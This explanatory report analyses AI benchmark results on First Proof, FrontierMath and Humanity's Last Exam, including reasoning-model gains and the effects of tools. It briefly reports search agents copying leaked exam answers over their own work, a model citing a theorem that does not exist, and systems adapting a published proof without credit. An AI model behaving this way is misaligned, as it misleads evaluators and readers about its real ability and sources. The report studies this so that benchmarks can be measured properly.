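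The first round was informal. Anyone could take part, and nobody checked how much human help the models had. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that its staff chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

The organisers ran the second round of First Proof themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty mathematicians then reviewed the anonymous solutions much as a journal would, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix it without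 anyone checking the correction.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil would probably have solved one more, but errors in OpenAI's API prevented it from submitting an answer to Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, which concerns a type of lattice, for $11. The two mathematicians who set it had needed four to five months of serious effort to reach their result. Problem 5, about a heat equation with random noise, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. ProofCouncil solved it differently and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human proof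 did. These are modest results by research standards, but most of the problems come from papers in preparation for publication.

How hard a problem was for humans did not predict whether the systems would fail on it. Larry Guth of MIT had proved the result in Problem 4 in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, yet no system came close. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to quote a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. More generally, the referees found that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, a fault that a test checking only the final number would miss.

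The systems did best when a similar result was already in the literature. On Problem 2, three of them passed by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a closely related conjecture, sometimes reusing his labels, and none properly credited it. Schwartz had worked on the original conjecture on and off for about four years. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything already published. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that in some cases the systems lacked one critical, unexpected idea. The sceptics' distinction between knowledge and new ideas therefore still partly held in June 2026, though for much harder problems than the school problems o3-mini had failed.

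Like HLE, the second round filtered its problems for difficulty. The mathematicians first tried them on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and no model solved any of the ten that the organisers kept. The models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro and weaker settings of GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.5 Pro. The screening with Gemini 3.1 Pro may help to explain why Momus did so badly, although technical faults also disrupted its run. The results probably understate how well the systems would do on unscreened research problems.

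By the third round, in October, OpenAI's strongest entrant was GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. It solved seven of the ten problems for $36, according to First Proof (2026), and a new version of ProofCouncil that used Astra solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Citations remained a weakness, and the referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

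This round penalised wrong proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. Siege, an Anthropic system that ran on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three problems and declined to answer five. MerLean, which also used Astra, solved only four, so a scaffold can apparently do worse than the model it uses. The problems and the scoring had changed since June, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate. For the same reason, the rise from five problems to seven for OpenAI's models is only a rough measure of progress.

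Models also solved problems that no person had solved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that Astra had settled ten long-open problems, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In October, OpenAI released solutions or partial results for 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, and that only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Mathematicians had begun to use such models in their own work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, they acknowledged using AI in a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial research contribution in 6%.

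It is no longer plausible that models with high scores are good only at short answers. But these results do not show that the scores of 2024 and 2025 indicated research ability, because the results came from later models with more training, including, in Google's case at least, training aimed specifically at proofs. The rising scores were a better sign of what later models would be able to do than of what models could do at the time.

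Even a very high score is a poor guide to how often a model will succeed at research. Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but only two of the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's Erdős collection, and OpenAI's October release covered about 9% of the problems the company had tried. Lower rates are natural on problems that mathematicians have failed to solve. First Proof also tests only part of research, since its problems are already stated and can be solved with short proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important, and say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do that.

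## What comparisons on the same base model show

A reasoning model and its own base model differ in fewer ways than one record-setting model and the next. They share the same pre-training, so a larger pre-training run or fresher data can't explain why one scores higher. Comparing them is the closest outsiders can get to a controlled experiment. But reasoning training also makes a model write far more before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training itself from the effect of the longer output.

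Models with a thinking switch help separate the effect of training from the effect of how a model answers. Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, can turn its long reasoning off or choose how many tokens it may use. The model's parameters stay the same across these settings, so any difference in score comes from how the model answers.

What switching thinking on or off changes differs between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares models from five families with thinking on and off. For one family, the "off" condition was minimal thinking, and the number of reasoning tokens per answer varied widely between companies. The gap between on and off is therefore useful for understanding one model, but a poor basis for comparing companies.

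### The pairs and their scores

Epoch AI measured the scores below on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (v1) and on OTIS Mock AIME, an AIME-style practice contest. The HLE scores come from Phan and colleagues. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then the score with it, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Pair | HLE | FrontierMath | Mock AIME | Same base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2.7%, 8.0% | 0%, 9% | 6%, 73% | Assumed |
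| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | —, 8.5% (text only) | 2%, — | 16%, 53% | Confirmed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 4.1%, — | 2%, 3% | 9%, 58% | Assumed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | — | 3%, 3% | 22%, 58% | Confirmed |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | — | 6%, 10% | 38%, 84% | Assumed |
| GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini | — | 5%, 17% | 45%, 82% | Assumed |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off and on | — | 6%, 7% | 40%, 69% | Confirmed |
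| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off and on | — | 5%, 10% | 36%, 78% | Confirmed |

GPT-4o and o1 are the only pair with scores for both models on both tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-4o solved at most one of the 290 problems and o1 solved about 26. That o1 score is for the December 2024 version at its high setting. Earlier versions of o1 solved almost nothing when FrontierMath launched a month before.

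On HLE, o1's odds of a correct answer were about three times GPT-4o's. The 5.3-point gap is well outside the margins of error on Scale AI's leaderboard, which are about 0.6 points for a score like GPT-4o's and 1.1 for one like o1's. Both models were used to filter the questions for difficulty, so neither had the advantage of questions selected to be hard only for the other.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's broader measure, o1 scores 13 points above GPT-4o, R1 scores 7 above DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 8 above its October 2024 predecessor. The thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, scores 6 above the instruction-following version released the same month. The best non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the gain from reasoning equaled roughly one year of ordinary progress in three of these pairs and about two years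 for o1.

### Which models really share a base

DeepSeek published how it built R1, so R1 and V3 certainly share a base model. But the V3 in the table is a chat model, which DeepSeek made by training that base differently. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, built on the older V2.5, so the gap between V3 and R1 probably understates what reasoning training adds. R1 also went through supervised training on written solutions, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

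OpenAI doesn't disclose which base model it used for each reasoning model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* tries to work this out from prices and knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which models' training data end. Models of similar size should cost about the same to use, and a reasoning model is very unlikely to come from a base model with a different cutoff. The forecasters' best guess is that o1 is GPT-4o with further training. A comment on *What is o3's base model?* gives late 2023 as the cutoff for both o1 and GPT-4o, which is consistent with that guess.

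o3's base model is less certain. AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI built the version it announced in December 2024 on GPT-4o, and the version it released in April 2025 on the newer and cheaper GPT-4.1. If so, o3's two FrontierMath scores, 25.2% and about 10%, came from different base models. Epoch AI also considers GPT-4.1 a likely base for the released version, but has not ruled out GPT-4o.

Such guesses can be wrong. Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project expected OpenAI to build it on GPT-4.5 or a new model of similar size. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which would be very unlikely if GPT-5 were built on GPT-4.5.

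The Claude pairing matters most because it is the only one that includes a model whose thinking can be turned on or off. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. It based this on Anthropic's description of 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as an "upgraded version" of 3.5 Sonnet, which is weak evidence.

The knowledge cutoffs, however, suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet don't share the same base model. Vals AI (2025), a company that tests models, lists October 2024 as the training cutoff for 3.7 Sonnet. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) reproduces the hidden instructions for 3.5 Sonnet, which date its last knowledge update to April 2024. That date may apply only to the June 2024 version. If it also applies to the October version, Anthropic must have done more pre-training before releasing 3.7,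 and part of the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 came from a better base model.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 10 points means something different on an easy test than on a hard one, so in August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI expressed the benefit of reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain. They asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 without reasoning training.

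They began with OpenAI's earlier GPT models, for which they had both test scores and estimates of training compute, and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. A common curve of this kind is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(log₁₀ C − c),

where p is the score, C is pre-training compute, c marks the amount of compute at which the score reaches 50%, and k is the increase in log-odds from each tenfold increase in compute. The next step is to put in the reasoning model's score, p*, and solve for the compute that would produce it:

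log₁₀ C* = c + ln(p* / (1 − p*)) / k.

Dividing C* by the compute that OpenAI actually used for the base model, C₀, gives the compute-equivalent gain, C*/C₀.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a base model scores 50%, its reasoning version scores 80%, and k is 1.4. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1.39, which on this curve takes 10^(1.39/1.4), or about ten times as much compute. If k were 0.7, the same scores would imply nearly a hundred times as much. Halving k squares the compute multiple, so a small error in the fitted curve can change the estimate a great deal.

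On the science test GPQA Diamond, Ho and Berg found a gain of about nine for o1 over GPT-4o. They repeated the calculation on mock AIME and on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set drawn from high-school competitions. Across the tests and pairs, including the Claude pair, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value near 10. For comparison, they think the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

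The range is wide partly because results vary from test to test with no obvious pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain at its largest thinking budget was four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH. Ho and Berg could not fit a curve for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok models because too few of them had the necessary data.

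There are also two known sources of bias. First, OpenAI's later models had better training methods as well as more compute. If all of their improvement is attributed to compute, as in a simple curve, the curve is too steep and the estimated gain is too small. Second, an error in the figure for the base model's compute can bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI labels its information on GPT-4o's training compute "speculative".

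Ho and Berg did not calculate a gain for FrontierMath or HLE. On FrontierMath it would be nearly impossible, because a curve fitted to models that all score about zero has no measurable slope. A very crude estimate is possible for HLE using GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and scored 5.4%. If GPT-4o used the same amount as GPT-4, the rise from GPT-4o's 2.7% to GPT-4.5's 5.4% implies that matching o1's 8.0% would take nearly 40 times GPT-4o's compute. If GPT-4o used twice as much as GPT-4, the multiple falls to about 13. Two points cannot establish a curve, but both figures are consistent with a gain of ten or more.

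### Dividing the Claude gain between training and tokens

A compute-equivalent gain of ten means that reasoning models are much better than their base models, but it doesn't separate the effect of their training from the effect of their longer answers. Ho and Berg estimated each effect using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with thinking on or off. They attributed the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off to training, and the further improvement with thinking on to inference compute. They found that the two contributed about equally. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, each would account for a factor of about three in a tenfold gain.

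Ho and Berg acknowledge that this division is flawed because 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, even with thinking off. The step attributed to training therefore also includes some extra inference compute.

Using the same data, Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores at its various thinking settings against the logarithm of the average number of tokens it wrote, drew a straight line through them, and read off the line's score at 3.5 Sonnet's token count. The difference between that score and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training, with token count held equal. The rest of the improvement, up to 3.7 Sonnet's best score, comes from longer answers.

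| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ord points out that if 3.7 Sonnet did have a better base model, that would account for part of the gain at equal tokens, and reinforcement learning would account for even less of it. Doubt about whether the two models share a base model is therefore less of a problem for this conclusion than for Epoch AI's.

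The mock AIME scores show why the two analyses disagree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9%, and 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% with thinking off and 58% with its largest thinking budget. The rise from 9% to 22% is 27% of the total improvement in percentage points. But Epoch AI's S-shaped curve gives more weight to gains near zero, much as log-odds do, and in log-odds the same rise is 40% of the total, close to half.

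Most of the remaining difference comes from how Epoch AI and Ord treat the extra tokens. Epoch AI attributes all 13 points of that step to training, while Ord attributes 4 to training and 9 to 3.7 Sonnet's longer answers. If we make a similar correction in log-odds and assume that the largest thinking budget multiplies tokens by 20, training accounts for between 18% and 26% of the improvement. Longer reasoning still accounts for most of the improvement on that scale, as Ord found when he considered S-shaped curves, but for less than 92%.

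Ord's figure of 4 points is also uncertain. Between thinking off and the largest budget, 3.7 Sonnet gained about 28 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, writing twice as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet adds 8 points, and writing three times as many adds 13. Epoch AI gives the ratio only as "2-3x", so the gain left for training could be anywhere from 5 points to zero.

The line also has to extend beyond the data, because 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than 3.5 Sonnet at every setting. Results from another model suggest that a straight line may not fit there. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that one model scored 68.9% on MMMU, a test with questions about images, with thinking off, but only 61.6% with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Its score passed the thinking-off score only once the budget reached about 4,000 tokens, and rose to 76.0% with 16,000. Turning thinking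 on is therefore not the same as adding tokens to an ordinary answer.

Giving both modes the same token limit can be very unfair to the thinking mode. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model scored 95.5% with thinking off and 18.4% with it on, because 99.3% of the thinking responses hit the limit before finishing. Ord's method avoids this problem by using the number of tokens the model generated rather than setting the same limit for both modes.

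A deeper problem is that the split between training and tokens depends on which is added first. Ord adds the training first, then the tokens. Nobody outside Anthropic can directly test how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained from the extra tokens without the training, but GPT-4o gained only about 4 points on AIME when OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 attempts. If 3.5 Sonnet had gained the same on mock AIME, the tokens would account for 4 of the 49 points and the training for the other 45, the reverse of Ord's result.

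On those numbers, training alone adds 4 points, extra tokens alone add 4, and the remaining 41 require both. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains of reasoning productively. His result is good evidence about cost, since users pay for the extra tokens with every question. It is much weaker evidence against the view that a new training method caused the rise, because without that method the extra tokens would probably have added very little.

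Some of the gain that depends on long answers can carry over to short answers when developers train a model on a reasoning model's solutions. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 scored 38% on mock AIME, up from 16% three months earlier, although it was still a chat model. By September, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct had scored 73%, the same as o1 at its medium setting. The data do not show how either company achieved this, but a chat model from late 2025 is a poor stand-in for a model without reasoning training.

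Ord also asked how the balance changes from one generation of reasoning models to the next. Results from Anthropic's Sonnet models give a partial answer. From 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the mock AIME score rose from 22% to 29% and then 36% with thinking off, and from 53% to 71% and then 78% with a budget of 32,000 thinking tokens. Thinking added 31 points for 3.7 Sonnet and 42 for each of the newer models, so the newer models both scored higher without thinking and gained more from it. However, Anthropic may have changed the base model between versions, so the improvements may not be due only to additional reinforcement learning.

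### From easier tests to FrontierMath and HLE

Comparing the two Claude models shows in the most detail where the gains came from, but only on tests much easier than FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2%, and 3.7 Sonnet scored 3% with thinking off and 3% or 4% with it on, depending on the thinking budget. One percentage point is about three problems, so these differences could be due to chance. A model that improved by 49 points on mock AIME still failed on nearly all FrontierMath problems.

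This could be a floor effect, with 3.7 Sonnet far below the level that most FrontierMath problems require. The test's scaffold may also have narrowed the gap between the two modes. The instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* encourage every model to consider different approaches and to try another if an answer fails a check. A model that follows such advice with thinking off also reasons at length, but in its visible text.

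The effect is clearer in later models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 15 FrontierMath problems with thinking off and 29 with it on. Both runs used the same parameters, so this is the best evidence in the table that longer reasoning alone can raise a FrontierMath score. But Claude Opus 4.1 gained only about three problems, so the benefit differs even between models from the same company.

The largest gap on FrontierMath is between GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 5%, and o4-mini, which scored 17% on its high setting and 19% on medium. It is one of the hardest gaps to interpret. AI Futures Project is guessing that GPT-4.1 mini is o4-mini's base model. OpenAI may also have trained its small models on the outputs of larger ones, so some of o4-mini's ability could come from a stronger model rather than from its own reasoning training.

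More than half of HLE is not mathematics, so the evidence from GPT-4o and o1 needs support from other subjects. Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the tests in Epoch AI's collection. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the tests, but scored more than 5 points higher on most of the others. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken, perhaps because developers find such tasks harder to check or had put less effort into them. HLE's answers are all checkable, which should favour reasoning models, but many of its questions depend on an obscure fact that a model cannot work out by reasoning.

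The pairs also cover only the early part of the rise. The highest FrontierMath score in any of them is o4-mini's 19%, well below GPT-5's, and OpenAI has not published a matching base model for GPT-5 or its successors. From o3 onwards, most of the increase on FrontierMath was between successive reasoning models. The later models may have had better base models, more reinforcement learning and longer answers, and we cannot hold any of the three fixed using the published scores.

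## Test settings, tools and web search

In early 2025, OpenAI published FrontierMath scores of about 9% and 32% for its small model o3-mini, and Epoch AI measured about 11%. The 23-point gap between OpenAI's two scores is about as large as the best score's gain between the benchmark's launch and GPT-5. A large part of a rise in scores could therefore come from changes in how testers run the same model.

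### o3-mini and o3 on FrontierMath

The chart that OpenAI (2025) published with o3-mini shows the model's lowest score, 9%, which it got without tools. The text below the chart gives a provisional figure of more than 32% solved on the first attempt, when OpenAI told the model to use Python and set its reasoning effort to high. Access to Python may not explain the increase, because Epoch AI's scaffold also lets a model run Python, and o3-mini scored only 11% there at the same effort setting. The difference between 9% and 11% is about six of the 290 problems, which could easily be chance.

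OpenAI must therefore have done more than provide Python. Epoch AI did not know what else it did, but suggested some mix of extreme compute, tools, a better scaffold and a majority vote over many attempts. A vote seems inconsistent with OpenAI's phrase "on the first attempt". The very long reasoning traces from the high-scoring run suggest that it used a lot of compute. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, which tested the model only in the ordinary chat window with a few tries per problem, also said that OpenAI had probably got more out of it.

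A different set of problems could explain some of the gap. If OpenAI used the 180 problems on which it had tested o3 in December, o3-mini's 32% means about 58 correct answers. Even if Epoch AI's 290 problems included all 180 and o3-mini failed all the others, its score would be 20%, nearly twice what Epoch AI found.

OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025. Epoch AI again suggested that the gap of about 15 points might come from a stronger scaffold, more inference compute and the change from 180 problems to 290. OpenAI also confirmed that the o3 it released in April was a different model from the December version, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, had tested.

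The change of problems cannot fully explain the difference here either. On the same extreme assumptions, the December model's roughly 45 correct answers would have given it a score of about 16% on the larger set. The change of model may not be needed to explain the difference, because OpenAI announced two scores for o3 in December, one of 10% or less and one above 25%. The early version therefore also scored about as low as the released one under some settings, presumably lighter ones.

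On ARC Prize's puzzles, the December version scored 76% with limited compute and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limit, which multiplied its odds of a correct answer by about 2.3. If compute had the same effect on the FrontierMath score, 25.2% with heavy compute would correspond to about 13% with less. This is only a plausibility check, because the two tests have little in common, but it suggests that compute alone could explain most of the gap.

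None of this makes the 25.2% false. OpenAI measured what its best system could do when cost hardly mattered, and Epoch AI measured what a customer could get. But people compared the 25.2% with the 2% that earlier models had scored, which was misleading because Epoch AI had tested those models under much more limited settings.

### Raising the token limit

When Epoch AI raised GPT-5's token limit tenfold, the model's score rose from 25% to 29%. The model and the problems stayed the same, so the higher limit explains the gain, apart from any variation between runs. Epoch AI now allows one million tokens per problem, after a tenfold increase, so the earlier limit was presumably about 100,000. The spring 2025 tests of o3 and o3-mini would have run under that earlier limit.

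The higher limit would probably not have brought the released o3 near 25%. It multiplied GPT-5's odds by about 1.2, which would raise o3 from 10% to 12%. If the higher limit also explains o4-mini's rise from 15–19% to about 27%, it multiplied that model's odds by about 1.8, which would raise o3 to about 17%. A higher limit only allows a model to think for longer, and OpenAI may have had some way of making o3 do so.

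### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Several developers have tested a model on HLE both with and without tools. The tools are usually Python and web search together. The last column shows whether the developer mentions any measure to keep the model away from pages that contain the answers. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Questions | Answer filter mentioned |
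|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 24.9% | 4.6 points | Full exam | Yes |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points | Full exam | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 25.3% | 35.2% | 9.9 points | Full exam | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | — | 44.9% | — | Text only | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | — | 45.8% | — | Full exam | Yes |

The Grok 4 scores are from Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The with-tools scores for the three later models are from Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which collects developers' own reports and notes which ones mention a filter. GPT-5's score without tools is from *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), which cites OpenAI's system card.

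Tools raised o3's score by about a quarter, GPT-5's by two-fifths and Grok 4's by half. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about as much as o3, rising from 21.6% to 26.9%, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were almost level without tools, but Grok 4 was more than three points ahead with them. The test setting therefore affects which model looks better as well as how high both score.

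Gemini 3 Pro probably scored at least eight points lower on HLE without tools than with them. HLE's official leaderboard focuses on models without tools, and its top score was still about 38% in February 2026. If Gemini 3 Pro was on that leaderboard, its score without tools was no higher than that.

GPT-5 gained twice as much from tools as o3 did. OpenAI had already trained o3 to decide when to search and when to run code, so having this training doesn't by itself explain the difference. GPT-5 may have had more such training, or a better search engine. A score with tools depends partly on the tools themselves. OpenAI warns that its browsing results may not be exactly reproducible through its API, because ChatGPT and the API use different search engines.

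### Code, search and parallel attempts

The best score that xAI announced for Grok 4, 50.7%, is almost exactly twice the 25.4% that the ordinary model scored without tools. Three changes separate the two figures. Python and web search took the score from 25.4% to 38.6%. Grok 4 Heavy's parallel agents took it to 44.4%. The remaining 6.3 points came from leaving out the questions with images, because xAI's 50.7% covers only the text questions. (*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts* describes the 44.4% as a score without tools, but xAI labels its full-exam chart as "with Python and Internet tools".)

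So tools account for about half of the doubling, and the parallel agents and the easier, text-only set of questions for about a quarter each. If both of Grok 4 Heavy's scores come from the same run, it answered roughly 1,110 of the 2,500 questions correctly, including 1,094 of the 2,158 text questions. That leaves about 16 correct answers to the 342 image questions, or 5%. Leaving out image questions changes the score much less for a model that can read images. On Zoom AI's leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 55.5% on the text questions and 54.0% on the full exam.

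OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* gives a cleaner measure of the effect of parallel attempts, because the agent had the same tools throughout. It scored 41.6% with one attempt per question and 44.4% when OpenAI ran up to eight attempts at once and kept the one in which the agent reported the highest confidence. Unlike pass@8, this method doesn't count a correct attempt if the agent is more confident in a wrong one.

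Choosing by confidence helps, which is slightly surprising because the models in HLE's launch tests were almost always confident and nearly always wrong. But the method can work with inaccurate confidence figures, as long as they are slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Other companies' Heavy versions gained somewhat more, about six points for Kimi K2 Thinking and five for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, both on the text questions.

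Extra computation can also raise scores a great deal without tools. Han and colleagues note that Google reported 34.8% for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 13 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without tools. Grok 4 gained as much from Python and search. Google may have trained Deep Think differently, so extra computation may not be the only reason for the gain.

Code is harder to separate from search on HLE, because most developers report only the two together. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of search by testing Tongyi DeepResearch with web search on and off on 149 medical and biological questions from the exam. They also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model from which Alibaba built the agent. Qwen answered 19 questions correctly, the agent without search 23, and the agent with search 37. Alibaba's further training therefore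 added four correct answers, and search added another 14. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but search clearly made the larger difference.

That result probably wouldn't carry over to the mathematics questions, where there is less to look up. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 Pro did no better on Tier 4 with web search than with Python alone. Search gave ChatGPT Agent no clear lead over GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3, though ChatGPT Agent solved some problems that no other model had. Code seems to help more than search with mathematics. OpenAI reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with Python, but warns against comparing this with scores from models that had no tools, since a computer makes that exam much easier.

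### Agents that find the answers online

An agent that searches the web for help with an HLE question may find the question itself, with its answer. It can then copy an answer it could not have worked out. Han and colleagues call finding the question this way *search-time contamination*. It differs from ordinary contamination, in which a model has seen the test during training.

HLE's organisers had put the questions on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, but only for users who request access. They also included a *canary string*, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to keep the exam out of their training data. The string would not have stopped a search agent from finding the questions. People with access also uploaded unrestricted copies, and some removed the string.

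In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, which co-created the exam, gave all of it to three search agents from Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved any page whose address contained both "huggingface" and "hle". This happened on 84, 86 and 80 questions respectively, or about 3.4% of those the agents completed. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the exam and submitted that instead.

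Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. To check whether those questions were simply easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, so the copies there had helped.

A fall of 15 points on 84 questions means about 13 fewer correct answers, or half a percentage point on the full 2,500-question exam. This could change the order of two models with nearly equal scores, but it is far too small to explain gains of five to 13 points from tools.

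Blocking one website does not remove every copy of the exam, so Han and colleagues also restricted the agents' searches in other ways. Without search, Sonar Deep Research scored about a third as high as normal. When limited to pages from before the exam's release, it scored well above that but clearly below normal. Much of what the agents found was therefore ordinary information that was online before anyone could have copied the exam.

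The pages published later also helped, though it is less clear why. Some may have been copies of the exam on other sites, or papers and blog posts that quoted its questions. Others could have been legitimate new sources. The date filter probably also let some later pages through, because it relies on information that some pages lack. The difference it made suggests that there were leaks outside Hugging Face, but it doesn't show how many.

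Wang and colleagues looked for leaks across the web by matching the text of each question against the pages that the agent read, and by having a language model judge whether a page gave away the answer. The agent's searches returned addresses associated with datasets or exam sites for 72 of the 149 HLE questions, but it read a page with the answer for only three, all of which it got right. At most three of the 14 correct answers that search added therefore came from leaks that the method detected. The method misses some leaks; on another medical test, it found 83% of those that human reviewers had identified.

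Wang and colleagues say that contamination could raise the HLE score by up to 4%. That matches the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those whose search results contained no suspicious addresses (20.8%). But the gap is a poor measure of copying, because most of the suspicious addresses never led to an answer and the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The three leaked answers amount to two percentage points of the score.

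Perplexity's agents may not be typical either. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, perhaps because their search tools could not read its dataset previews. These agents may still find leaks elsewhere. On MedQA, an older set of medical exam questions with many copies online, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions, though it scored nearly as well without search (97%) as with it (99%).

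Some developers try to prevent copying. For o3's browsing results, OpenAI blocked websites on which it had seen models cheat, and had another reasoning model read every attempt. OpenAI marked an attempt wrong if that model found that the attempt had used a page whose main purpose was to give the answer. An attempt could still count if it used a paper or reference work that happened to contain the answer. OpenAI also used a blocklist for GPT-5 Pro, which scored 42.0% with Python and search, as Stark Insider (2025) reports from the company's chart.

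Most of the attempts that OpenAI rejected involved questions whose exact solutions were on several websites unconnected to HLE. Contributors were supposed to write original questions that were hard to look up, but apparently did not in these cases. Such questions would be easy for any search agent, even if nobody had copied the exam.

Zoom AI found no mention of a filter for Grok 4 or for OpenAI's Deep Research. The lack of a filter may have contributed to Grok 4's unusually large gain from tools. But if leaked copies helped Grok 4 only as much as they helped Perplexity's agents, they would account for about half a point of the 13-point gain.

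### How much of the rise comes from tools

On FrontierMath, access to tools explains very little of the rise in Epoch AI's own scores. Epoch AI let the models it tested at launch run Python, and they solved at most 2% of the problems. GPT-5 later scored 29% with the same kind of access and a token limit ten times as high. The higher limit accounts for about four points of the 27-point rise. Newer models may make better use of Python, but that is an improvement in the models. Test settings had a much larger effect on OpenAI's own early scores for o3-mini and o3.

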